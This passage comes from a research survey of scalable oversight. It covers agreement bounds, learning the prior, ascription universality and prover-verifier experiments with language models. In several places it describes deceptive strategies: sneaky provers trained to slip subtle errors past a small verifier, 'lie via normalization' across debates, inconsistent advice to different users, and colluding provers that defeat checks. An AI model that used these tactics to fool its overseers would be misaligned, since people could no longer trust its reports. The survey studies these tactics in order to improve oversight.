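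The third bound also grows with D, the number of states. If a state has to record the answers to 20 yes/no questions, D is more than a million.

Nayebi's upper bound is

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages, again up to a constant factor. The first term is the cost of finding a common prior, and the second is the cost of agreeing once the agents have one. The powers are high because the agents split the permitted probability of failure between all the tasks and all the pairs, and Aaronson's bound for many agents contains the square of that probability. For just two people with a common prior, the earlier M²/(δε²) is a better limit.

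### Finding a common prior by talking

In Nayebi's procedure, the agents exchange estimates and rule out states, as Alice and Bob did with the cards. After every round, a program looks for a single prior that would explain all the agents' current beliefs. If there is one, everyone adopts it, and otherwise they continue.

Nayebi argues that while the agents disagree, at least one of them must hear a surprising number, and so rule out a state, within about N messages. Each of the N agents can rule out a state fewer than D times, so the process takes at most about N²D messages.

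This argument works for agents with a common prior, but it doesn't seem to hold without one. If the two people who give heads 0.5 and 0.1 have no evidence and know each other's priors, neither is surprised by the other's number, so neither rules anything out. They can repeat their numbers forever, even though no single prior fits both. The upper bound can therefore apply only where the agents have enough private evidence to learn from each other.

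When the procedure succeeds, it is because the agents have learned more about the actual state. In the extreme case, they have all identified it, and their original priors no longer matter. The procedure doesn't show which prior was more reasonable, so it would not help a person and a model whose priors differ on a question that no evidence can settle.

### Rare cases and "all human values"

Nayebi also considers agents with limited computing power, which estimate each other's beliefs by sampling, as in Aaronson's simulation. The time they need can grow exponentially with the number of tasks, agents and states. Even for two agents with a common prior, one task and very loose standards (ε = δ = 1/2), Nayebi's formula gives a step count about 19 trillion digits long.

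Rare states cause a separate problem. If two priors differ only on a state with a probability of one in a million, an agent that samples at random needs about a million samples to come across it. Nayebi proves that for some priors the number of samples grows exponentially with D.

Nayebi concludes from this that "reward hacking is globally inevitable", meaning that systems will find ways to score well without doing what people intended. This claim goes further than the theorem, which shows that a sampling procedure can miss a rare state on which two agents disagree. Whether a particular system would exploit such a state depends on how it was trained and what it can find. The practical advice that people should concentrate their checks on the rare situations where errors do the most damage is easier to accept.

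Nayebi similarly concludes that agreement on "all human values" is intractable because there would be too many tasks, so people should choose a short list they can agree on or set priorities among their aims. The lower bounds support this for a long list of unrelated values. But they are worst-case results, and each task in the framework has its own set of states, so what the agents learn in one task need not help with the next.

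Many real questions have something in common. For example, a single guide to dog breeds might be enough to answer a thousand questions about which breed is in a photograph, without a separate discussion of each. Nayebi accepts that agreement is more feasible where tasks have a structure that people can exploit.

### Sharing background knowledge

Paul Christiano proposed a way to use such structure, called learning the prior. The model looks for background knowledge that would let a person answer the questions, and the person then answers them. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano, explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

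Her example is a set of dog photographs labelled by breed, in which every husky is standing on snow. People want labels for a second set, in which some huskies are on grass. A neural network trained on the first set might learn to label a picture "husky" whenever its lower half has many white pixels. This rule fits every labelled photograph but misses the huskies on grass. A person would find it far less plausible than the rule that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

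The method has four steps, where z stands for the background knowledge, in this case a written guide to dog breeds:

1. People say how plausible various guides are before seeing any labelled photographs. A model learns to imitate these judgements, which gives Prior(z).
2. People read a guide and say how likely each label is for a given photograph if the guide is right. A model learns to imitate these judgements too, which gives P(y | x, z) for the label y of the photograph x.
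3. A computer searches for the guide with the highest value of log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), where the sum runs over all the labelled photographs.
4. People use the winning guide to label a random sample of the new photographs, and a model learns from them to label the rest.

Suppose people consider the "fluffy dog" guide 100 times as plausible as the "white pixels" guide. With either guide, a person would give each husky on snow a 0.9 probability of being a husky. The two guides fit the labelled photographs equally well, so the choice between them depends only on the human prior, which favours the first guide by 100 to 1.

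If ten of the labelled huskies had been on grass, the second guide would have given each of those a probability of, say, only 0.1. The data alone would then favour the first guide by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, to 1. Data can therefore outweigh the human prior. A guide that people found a million times less plausible than its rival would still end up more probable if it did this much better on each of seven photographs.

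The human prior matters most where the labelled data can't distinguish between explanations. If people's sense of what is plausible is wrong there, the method will pick the wrong guide, and the labelled data won't reveal the mistake.

Finding a good guide may take far more computation than the verifier has, but the verifier can judge whether a guide is plausible and fits the known cases. The model supplies the guide, much as the short seed could replace an infeasible search in the pseudorandom example. The verifier then works out the probabilities itself.

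### From one guide to joint probabilities

Shared background knowledge can also give the verifier joint probabilities, as long as that knowledge includes uncertainty. Suppose two guides remain possible after people have seen the labelled data, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. For a new photograph of a dog on grass, the first guide gives "husky" a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1. The overall probability of "husky" is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

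For two such photographs, the probability that both show huskies is 0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.49. A verifier that knew only the two marginal probabilities and treated the photographs as independent would get 0.58² = 0.34. The photographs are related because the same guide is right or wrong about both, and the verifier can work out that relationship for any number of photographs without discussing each combination.

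A method that keeps only the best guide would give 0.9 for one photograph and 0.81 for two, without accounting for the 40% chance that the guide is wrong. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later commentary, points out that Christiano wanted z to express a full range of possibilities with their probabilities, although some descriptions of the method read as if it picks one best guess. Barnes's more detailed version also lets z represent a distribution over hypotheses.

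### What the background knowledge could look like

A written guide may be enough for dogs, but Barnes doubts that text can convey everything a capable model has learned. A description of everything an image model knows would be extremely long, and she finds it much less clear how to help a person understand instructions about protein folding. Searching through long texts is also hard, because small changes to the wording don't clearly show which way to search next.

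Barnes suggests using a neural network with notes on what its parts do. A note might say that one unit responds to dogs' ears. A person could then run the network and see which features it detected, without following every calculation.

The notes would have to be true, and good predictions don't guarantee that. If the note on the network's snow detector said "husky detector", the labelled photographs would not reveal the error. A person who inspected the connections might notice it, because the supposed husky detector would get no input from the parts that detect ears, tails or fur. Step 1 is meant to give a network with a false note like this a low prior.

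If z is as large as a library, nobody can read all of it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares using z to answering questions with the help of Wikipedia, where a person reads only the relevant pages. Those pages are enough for predicting a label, since the person needs to know only about dogs like the one in the picture, but not for estimating Prior(z), which is the probability of the whole library.

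The method is still a research idea. According to the same commentary, Barnes said in an interview that no version they had in mind seemed likely to work, though she thought the direction was right. Christiano later gave up the idea of a separate model that writes out everything another network knows, and came to think that z would have to follow that network's structure more closely.

### The probability of a whole library

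In notes from January 2021, Irving focuses on how to assign a probability to the whole of z. A person may be able to judge a single statement, but the statements depend on one another. He gives four versions of a sentence about huskies, with small changes such as "big" for "large", and one sentence about tomatoes usually being red. Suppose each has a probability of 0.9.

| Statements | Joint probability | If treated as independent |
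|---|---|---|
| One about huskies | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| All four about huskies | about 0.9 | 0.66 |
| All four, and the one about tomatoes | about 0.8 | 0.59 |

Someone who wanted to discredit a true account could add more rewordings. Forty of them would still have a joint probability close to 0.9, but a judge who assumed they were independent would calculate 0.015. Irving compares this to lying with statistics, where an adversary makes a set of statements look improbable by picking ones that seem independent but aren't.

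The opposite trick is also possible. If forty independent statements, each with probability 0.9, look like rewordings of each other, a judge might assign the whole set a probability of 0.9. The correct probability is 0.015, and on average four of the forty would be false.

Sorting the statements into groups doesn't solve the problem, because the groups may have no boundaries. A language model can often write a series of sentences that changes gradually from one about huskies to one about tomatoes. Each sentence is closely related to its neighbours, and the first and last are almost independent, but there is no natural place to divide the series. *Notes on Learning the Prior* cites an experiment in which researchers had a language model write such series. Halfway through one, "i can't do it" was followed by "i can do it". If z contained both statements, z would have probability 0.

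Stating a joint distribution, as Bob did for ten subclaims in prover-estimator debate, isn't feasible here. Even 300 statements in z would have more combinations of truth values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

### Judging a few statements at a time

People usually cope with such problems by arguing from a small number of statements whose connections they can think through. Irving hoped that something similar might work here. His n-way assumption is that the probability of the whole can be calculated from the probabilities of all groups of n statements, for some small n.

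*Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this can't be true in general. Each row of the table describes three statements of the form "the roll is one of these two numbers".

| Three statements about the roll | Each statement | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2; 1 or 3; 2 or 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 or 2; 1 or 3; 1 or 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The single and pairwise probabilities are the same in both rows, but all three statements can be true together only in the second. In the first case, a dishonest debater could cite the pairwise probabilities as evidence that all three might well be true together. Probabilities for larger groups can also be insufficient. In the example of ten claims of which an odd number are true, even the probabilities for groups of nine don't determine the probability that all ten are true.

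Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suggested settling the matter by ordinary debate. One side claims that z has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, the product of 10⁻¹³ for the first half and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The other side disputes the second number. They keep dividing the disputed part until it is a single sentence, and then debate how likely that sentence is, given everything else in z.

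Irving replied that this protocol would end by asking a person about only one or two statements, so it seemed to rely on the n-way assumption with n = 2. Shah answered that a person couldn't immediately judge a sentence given everything else in z, so the debate would have to continue, with both sides quoting from z as they would from any other large source. Irving didn't know what such a debate would look like, and took this as some evidence that no suitable protocol exists, or at least that finding one would take work.

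He did not think the assumption had to hold exactly. Numerical programs round their numbers, but a well-designed one keeps the resulting errors within known limits, and no one, however intelligent, can find an input that exceeds them. If researchers understood how badly the n-way assumption could fail, they could leave a large enough margin for error, but nobody has yet worked out what that margin should be.

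### Consistency across conversations

A model can also exploit the fact that each conversation covers only a few possibilities. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 possibilities is true, and the possibilities are split among 100 debates, ten to each. In every debate, the model claims that its ten possibilities have a combined probability of 0.5. Each claim may sound reasonable, but across all the debates the probabilities add up to 50 instead of 1.

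Irving calls this strategy "lie via normalization", because probabilities are normalised when they add up to 1. No single debate reveals it, but a verifier could detect it by sampling several groups, since the probabilities of any three add up to 1.5. This is the same kind of check as Kato's, except that here someone has to choose which separate conversations to compare.

Answers to questions that look unrelated can also contradict each other. Irving borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who argues that economic stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to price, and that a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it responds weakly. A model might recommend stimulus to one person and a higher minimum wage to another, and give each of them the answer about supply that supports its recommendation. If both questions came up in one debate, the opponent could show that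 the two recommendations depend on contradictory assumptions about supply.

Evan Hubinger, who published Irving's notes, proposed letting a debater cite what its opponent would have said about another question before the current debate began. The opponent would then have to be consistent across all debates. But the judge still has to see any contradiction, and if it appears only across thousands of answers taken together, there may be no short way to show it to a person.

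### Better informed than any simpler computation

Christiano has also tried to define success for every question at once. His definition, in *Towards formalizing universality*, involves an overseer, such as a person judging a debate between two models, and a computation the overseer examines, such as a trained neural network. The overseer is ascription universal if it is better informed than any computation that is simple enough compared with the overseer.

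To apply the definition, we need a way to decide what each side believes. We ask the overseer and take its answers as its beliefs. For the computation, Christiano allows any reasonable method. We could ask it questions or, if it is a chess program, infer its beliefs about the position from its moves. If a program outputs 1 for a prime number and would have output 0 for a composite one, we could say that it knows the number is prime. The overseer has to be better informed than the computation under every such method of assigning beliefs.

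A commenter objected that behaviour alone doesn't determine what a system believes, so we would be choosing its beliefs for it. Christiano replied that he does not assume there is one correct answer. Crediting a program with arbitrary opinions doesn't make the overseer's task harder, because arbitrary opinions are easy to beat. The task is difficult when the computation has done real work that makes its beliefs accurate.

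"Better informed" can't mean more accurate on every question. Even true evidence sometimes moves a reasoner in the wrong direction, as happened to Bob when the card was 2. Christiano's condition is about trust instead. Let E stand for our own expectations, A(X) for the overseer's estimate of a quantity X, and Φ for any simple fact about what the overseer and the computation believe. The overseer's beliefs dominate the computation's if, for every X between fixed limits and every such Φ,

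E[X | Φ] = E[A(X) | Φ].

Suppose we learn that the overseer gives a claim a probability of 0.3 and the model gives it 0.7. If the overseer dominates the model, our own probability should be 0.3, because the overseer's probability already accounts for whatever led the model to 0.7. If ours would be 0.4 instead, we think the model's probability reflects information that the overseer's doesn't.

Conversation calibration also requires a party's estimate to be right given the other party's last number. Universality is stronger because it applies to what the model believes as well as what it states, and it covers every quantity, including every conjunction, rather than a sequence of questions with known outcomes. But it refers to our expectations, so no set of outcomes can confirm that it holds.

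### What the overseer would have to understand

No single overseer could be better informed than every possible computation, since a larger computation could always have more information. Christiano therefore allows the overseer's resources to grow with the computation it examines. Ideally, the overseer would need to be only slightly more powerful than that computation. In a practical version, the overseer could also inspect the model and its training.

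He is most concerned with programs that people trust because they have worked in the past. A training process might search through many programs, find one that predicts known answers well, and apply it to new questions. An overseer can't dismiss this program's beliefs just because nobody understands them, because its success is a good reason to think they are accurate.

In the easiest case, the program reasons from a few general rules, such as that Bob's eyes twitch more when he is lying. An overseer that can see the training data could check how well the rules explain the data, conclude that they are probably true, and follow the program's reasoning from them. Learning the prior uses the same calculation to select a guide.

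A harder case is a program that simulates a room atom by atom. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation contains a lot of information about them, but only as positions of atoms. The overseer has to work out how the atoms relate to people before it can use that information. Christiano hopes this is not much harder than finding the simulation, because the simulation had to relate atoms to familiar facts to make useful predictions.

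In the hardest of Christiano's examples, a computation predicts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a large table of numbers according to mathematical rules. One of those numbers is the forecast. The overseer could easily learn that the forecasts are good, but would find it much harder to learn what the other numbers mean and whether to trust them. Christiano thinks a sufficiently careful Bayesian could learn this by looking for a simple explanation of both why the table follows its rules and why its forecasts succeed. He calls this reasoning very speculative and doesn't think any of the practical designs he lists would be universal without further ideas.

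### Universal from whose perspective

The same overseer can be universal for one person and not for another, because the definition uses our own expectations. If we know a fact the overseer doesn't, we will sometimes trust our own estimate more than the overseer's, and the condition fails. Christiano says that a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from his perspective unless he believes Alice knows everything he knows.

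The dependence also causes the opposite problem, because someone who believed everything the overseer said would find that any overseer met the condition, however badly informed. The definition is therefore only as good as the judgement of the person applying it. Christiano would prefer a definition based on justified belief, which would not depend on a particular person, but he notes that philosophers have long worked on similar problems without solving them.

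He defends the subjective version by arguing that people worry about AI because they expect something bad to happen. Suppose a model proposes a computer with a hidden flaw that would let an attacker take it over. If the overseer is universal from our perspective, we don't expect the model to know of a working flaw that the overseer has missed. The model might still succeed by luck, for instance by acting on an assumption that seems silly to the overseer but turns out to be true.

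The perspective becomes a larger problem if the overseer relies on people who see only short, simple pieces of text. Christiano considers such limits because complicated inputs could lead people to behave badly. But the limits also keep people from using everything they know, so the overseer would fail the test from the perspective of anyone with full knowledge. We would have to judge it from a weaker, "impoverished" perspective.

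A commenter objected that we should not, by default, trust a perspective weaker than our own. From such a perspective, a model might seem unable to trick the overseer only because the perspective is too weak to reveal the trick.

Christiano answered with an example. Suppose someone convinces you that you would expect an AI system to have good results if you didn't know much chemistry. He thinks you should be fairly happy with this. The system might cause a chemical disaster that you could have foreseen with your knowledge of chemistry, but overall you should not expect a safety problem. He also said that a better definition would remove the need for such an argument, and that he expected to change the current definition before anyone built a system that depended on it.

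This is a reasonable answer if the aim is to avoid disaster and there is no reason to suspect chemistry. It is less satisfactory if the verifier is meant to share the model's probabilities on every question. Someone who doesn't know chemistry might give each of two proposed reactions a 0.5 chance of exploding, and trust an overseer that did the same, even though a chemist would know which one explodes.

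## Smaller language models that check larger ones

Nobody has built an overseer that meets Christiano's definition. Experiments with language models usually have the more modest aim of getting a small model to identify which of a larger model's answers are correct.

Many of these experiments use a prover-verifier game, which Cem Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021 and tried on small networks. A large model, the prover, writes a solution, and a small model, the verifier, outputs a probability that the solution is correct. In each round of training, the verifier learns to recognise wrong solutions, and the prover then learns to write solutions that the improved verifier rates as likely to be correct.

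### Training a prover and a verifier in rounds

Kirchner and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, played this game in 2024 with grade-school maths problems and models from the GPT-4 family, which are now several generations old. The same large model played the helpful prover and the sneaky one, depending on its prompt. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier trains on solutions from the untrained prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect.
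2. The prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem. A solution that the verifier scores below the batch average earns −1. A solution with an above-average score earns the amount by which it beats the average if its answer suits the prover's role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one). Otherwise it loses that amount.

Both models then go back to their starting state, and only the collection of example solutions carries over to the next round.

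The sneaky prover's mistakes became harder to see. In an early round, it speculated in one solution about why a man was selling lemonade. In a later round, it worked on a problem about two flatmates who split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. A gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet, so they need three gallons and should pay $75 each. The prover set out every step clearly but gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, rounded up to four gallons, and concluded that each flatmate should pay $100.

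A verifier could do well in this game without checking any maths if the two provers wrote in different styles. At the end of the first round, a very small model could tell their solutions apart almost perfectly. By the last round, the small model could do little better than guess, so the verifier could no longer rely on style. Under another reward, which put producing the right kind of answer ahead of being convincing, the two styles remained easy to tell apart and the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool.

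### A score that ranks solutions

In the mathematical version of the game, the verifier's output is a number between 0 and 1. In the experiments it was a score V that could be any number, positive or negative. The verifier learned from pairs containing one correct and one incorrect solution, using the formula

Pr[the first is the correct one] = 1 / (1 + e^−(V₁ − V₂)).

If two solutions score 3 and 1, the first has a 0.88 probability of being the correct one. The probability is the same if they score 2 and 0, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. The scores can therefore show which solution is more likely to be right, but not whether either one's probability of being right is 0.3 or 0.9.

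Kirchner and colleagues chose this method for convenience and report that training on ordinary probabilities made little difference to how the game developed. But a verifier that gave ordinary probabilities would still have learned them from a training set in which half the solutions were correct. Suppose the real prover is right 80% of the time, and its right and wrong solutions otherwise look like those in training. The odds that a solution is correct are then four times higher than in training, so a solution that should have received a probability of 0.5 in training should now receive 0.8.

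The study measured the prover's accuracy, the verifier's ability to rank solutions and resist attacks, and the accuracy of human checkers. It did not measure calibration. The prover never gave a probability for its answer, so the study could not show whether the verifier had come closer to the prover's probabilities.

### How small the verifier can be

Kirchner and colleagues found that the game worked when the verifier's initial training used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth as much computing as the prover's. When it used a ten-thousandth as much, training in the game became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust from round to round, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read.

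The researchers suspect that a very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions at all, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself. They also admit that they may not have found the best training settings for verifiers of these sizes.

The team then trained new sneaky provers to attack the verifiers. After the initial round, none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4. These results cover only the attacks the team tried, so they do not establish soundness against every prover of that size.

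### Human checkers and the cost of clarity

The team also asked 75 people to judge solutions, allowing up to 45 seconds per solution. After excluding four people who seemed to be guessing, they had 15,983 judgements. Over the rounds of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly, even though only a small model had served as the checker in training.

When the prover was trained only to get answers right, people found its solutions harder to check. It began solving each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was correct. The helpful prover's final solutions were about as easy to check as the original model's, but it got fewer answers right than the prover trained only for correctness. The team calls this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier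 Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the prover trained only for correctness.

The human results are good evidence that training against a small verifier can make solutions easier for people to check. However, the test used equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and left out problems that the prover always or never solved, which were about a third of the total in each round, so people's accuracy could be different in ordinary use of the model. The test also recorded only people's verdicts, not how confident they were.

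In a smaller test of the sneaky prover, people seemed to catch fewer of its mistakes in later rounds. The test involved only ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve a problem and another could rewrite its solution for the verifier. Kim and Lee tested this idea in February 2026. They first trained a solver only to get answers right. They then kept the solver unchanged and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them, while keeping the solver's final answer.

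Their definition of checkability no longer requires the solver to be right on every problem, only that the verifier accept its correct solutions and reject its wrong ones. This is closer to what someone who relies on a fallible model needs.

A sneaky translator also tries to convince the verifier of wrong answers. It receives the true answer, so it can avoid giving that answer without having to solve the problem. The solver and translators were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier was a version of Qwen2 with 1.5 billion. On 1,024 test problems, the results were:

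| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Prover in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. Kim and Lee judged from samples that the translations became shorter and better structured, but they did not ask people to check the solutions, so this is weak evidence that the solutions were easier to verify. They also note that the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score.

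In the theoretical version of the game, the honest translator gets a higher reward for being convincing even when the solver is wrong. The verifier has to catch the solver's errors, which occurred on 43% of the test problems. In training, Kim and Lee reversed the reward for above-average verifier scores when the solver was wrong.

Their verifier was trained with a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, so it could in principle have become calibrated. The published results include the accuracy of the answers and the verifier's average raw score, but they don't show how its probabilities compare with how often the answers were correct. They also leave out the solver's probabilities. The solver might have been almost certain of some answers and guessing at others, but the translator only had to preserve the answers, not the solver's confidence in them.

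### Letting the verifier ask questions

The verifiers in these experiments read one solution and score it. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2025) instead lets the verifier and prover exchange several messages, as in sum-check, and trains both to have more useful conversations.

In the first task, the verifier had to decide whether two networks of about ten points had the same pattern of connections. It could pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. If the prover kept finding a good match, the networks were probably the same. Verifiers learned to recognise matching networks almost perfectly. Talking to the prover helped most when the verifier could not do the task alone but could learn to use the prover's replies.

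In a harder task, GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether a program did what its description required, with GPT-4o as the prover. Each problem came with a working program and a copy with a subtle bug, typically made by changing about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, conversations with one prover, or with two provers that couldn't communicate with each other, improved the verifier's accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone.

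Part of that gain may be due to a weak baseline. The verifier trained alone accepted few programs at first, and training it only on the cases it had judged correctly made it accept even fewer. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its guesses with the true answers during training, it became much more accurate. The same change had only a small effect on the verifiers that talked to provers, and made some of them less accurate.

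The researchers also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases the verifier got wrong every time. Most of the conversation methods had far fewer such cases than the verifier trained alone. This count can reveal programs that the verifier always gets wrong, which a high average can hide, but only among the programs tested.

The study therefore measured accuracy and acceptance, but not calibration or how closely the verifiers matched GPT-4o's probabilities. The repeated runs do not show what probability a verifier assigns to a program being correct. If a verifier accepts a program in seven of ten runs, 0.7 measures how consistent its verdicts are, and the programs it accepts at that rate might all be correct or all be wrong.

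One of the methods deliberately prevents the verifier from learning anything except whether the answer is right. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that this could stop people from copying a company's model by questioning it. This restriction would also stop the verifier from learning what the model's confidence was based on.

### Deliberation between untrained models

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, used existing models without any further training. Their aim is selective prediction, which means giving an answer only when it is likely to be right and otherwise passing the question to a person or a stronger model. The conversation works as follows:

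1. The prover picks an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five subclaims and a short argument.
2. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the subclaim it finds most doubtful.
3. If the verifier challenges a subclaim, the prover defends it and may change its answer. The verifier then decides again.
4. After 12 turns without a decision, the attempt counts as a rejection.

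An answer counts as high-confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has not changed it. Coverage is the fraction of all answers that meet this condition, and precision is the fraction of those that are correct.

One question is about how to design a quick test for an outbreak of a retrovirus. The prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the correct answer but claimed that the virus's RNA must be converted to DNA before anyone can sequence it. The verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, objected that modern machines can read RNA directly. In response, Sonnet corrected its overstatement, saying instead that conversion was the standard, validated method. Haiku accepted this claim without any evidence and accepted the answer.

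The researchers tested several pairs of models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and harder test.

| Questions | Prover | Verifier | Coverage | Precision | Other answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
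| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5-pro, up to six attempts | 75% | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
| Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

The figures may vary considerably between runs. An appendix lists a run of the standard method on GPQA, apparently with the same Sonnet and Haiku pair, that had 54.5% coverage and 93.5% precision. Sedoc and colleagues do not explain why this differs from the main result.

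### A small verifier that did well

GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 85 of GPT-5.4's answers, and only two of them were wrong. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for its precision runs from about 92% to 99%, but this is still a good result for a verifier much smaller than the prover.

It achieved this by accepting few answers. In chemistry it accepted only about 15 of 93, all of them correct, but more than half of the answers it did not accept were also correct. Sedoc and colleagues argue that a verifier can catch a wrong sign or an incorrect ratio in a chemical derivation without knowing the answer. That is plausible, but the totals would look much the same if the verifier accepted only answers to easy questions, and the study does not distinguish between these explanations.

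A simpler method worked about as well for Claude Sonnet. The researchers asked Sonnet each GPQA question eight times and kept an answer only when all eight attempts agreed. This gave 72% coverage and 91.5% precision. A stricter version of the Haiku verifier, prompted to challenge by default, reached 65% coverage and 89.9% precision. Repeating each question took eight model calls, compared with about six for the conversation.

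The verifier still added information beyond the agreement among attempts. When all eight attempts agreed and the strict verifier accepted the answer, 96.3% of the answers were correct. When all eight agreed but the verifier did not accept the answer unchanged, the repeated method was right only 77.1% of the time. A person using both checks could give answers in these two groups different probabilities.

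### A verifier that accepted confident replies

Gemini Flash-Lite had almost the same precision as GPT-5.4-mini, but its verdicts were much less informative. Over 90% of the answers it did not accept were also correct. Sedoc and colleagues give it as their example of a verifier that challenges answers but then accepts any confident-sounding reply, and add that it rejected correct and incorrect answers at roughly the same rate.

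The percentages imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro got only about 11 of the 198 questions wrong. Flash-Lite did not accept about eight of those 11 wrong answers, but it also did not accept 78 of the 187 correct ones. This is better than chance, though 11 errors are too few to measure it well. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also right so often that no verifier could improve much on simply trusting it.

Haiku did worse on Humanity's Last Exam, where the answers it accepted were correct less often than those it didn't accept. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted claims it couldn't evaluate at all. A verifier could accept an argument whose flaw is hard to locate, like the obfuscated arguments in debate, for the same reason.

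They describe this collapse as a warning that can be detected without knowing the correct answers. But calculating either percentage requires knowing which answers are correct. Someone using the same pair on questions without known answers would see only that Haiku had accepted 31% of the answers.

The method also assumes the prover defends its real best answer. The researchers say a strategic prover, or two models working together, could defeat the method.

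### Turning verdicts into probabilities

The deliberation study measured accuracy, coverage and precision but did not collect probabilities from either model. It therefore can't show whether either model was calibrated or how close the verifier's probabilities were to the prover's. Its results can still show how much a verdict could improve someone's forecasts.

Someone who knows the GPQA results for each pair could estimate the probability that a new answer is correct. Without the verifier's verdict, they would use the prover's overall accuracy. With it, they could use one probability for accepted answers and another for the rest, such as 0.976 and 0.628 for GPT-5.4. The table gives the average squared error in each case.

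| Prover and verifier | Without verdicts | With verdicts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 0.173 | 0.143 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet and Haiku | 0.178 | 0.160 | 0.018 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 0.052 | 0.051 | 0.001 |

Of the two verifiers with a precision above 97%, one therefore gives verdicts that improve the probabilities about 30 times as much as the other's. A verifier can have high precision simply because the prover is usually right.

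These probabilities depend on the reference distribution. Someone who applied the Sonnet and Haiku figures from GPQA to Humanity's Last Exam would assign 0.842 to accepted answers, of which only 15.2% are correct. Their average squared error would be about 0.37, compared with 0.25 for assigning 0.5 to every answer.

Two probabilities also can't represent finer differences in the prover's confidence. GPT-5.4 might have been nearly certain of some answers that its verifier did not accept and almost undecided about others. To find out whether the verifier came to share that confidence, researchers would have to record the prover's probability for each answer, ask the verifier for its own before and after the conversation, and see whether the gap between the two had narrowed.

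### Rewarding the truth over a good lie

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that a judge's accuracy is the wrong way to compare methods for supervising strong models. A judge who believed everything would be accurate as long as the model was usually honest, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time when the researchers let it choose which answer to argue for. But such a judge would believe a lie just as readily, so the model would gain nothing by being honest.

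Their benchmark therefore runs each method twice, with the stronger model arguing for the true answer in one run and for a false answer in the other. Each time, the judge gives a probability to the answer the model supports. The score is

log(probability given to the truth) − log(probability given to the lie).

A judge who gives the truth 0.8 and the lie 0.6 scores log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The judge who believes everything scores 0. But a judge who gives the truth 0.08 and the lie 0.06 also scores 0.29, despite almost always disbelieving the truth. The score rewards a method for making honesty more persuasive than lying, and it can be high even when the judge's probabilities are badly calibrated.

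The researchers tried several methods on 100 grade-school maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used a squared-error version of the score, which has a maximum of 2. They also report the squared error of the judge's probabilities, weighted by how often a model seeking approval would argue for each answer. This error is summed over the two possible answers, so a judge that always gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has an error of 0.5.

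| Method | Advantage of truth | Judge's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 0.24 |
| Judge reads one model's argument | 1.23 | 0.34 |
| Judge questions one model | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.55 to 0.63 |
| Judge reads a debate between two models | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.14 to 0.16 |

After questioning one model, the judge gave worse probabilities than if it had assigned 0.5 to every answer. A similar conversation usually helped in *Trust but Verify*, but the prover there defended the answer it thought best, whereas the model here argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. Asking questions may therefore help a weak verifier only if the stronger model is honest or has an opponent.

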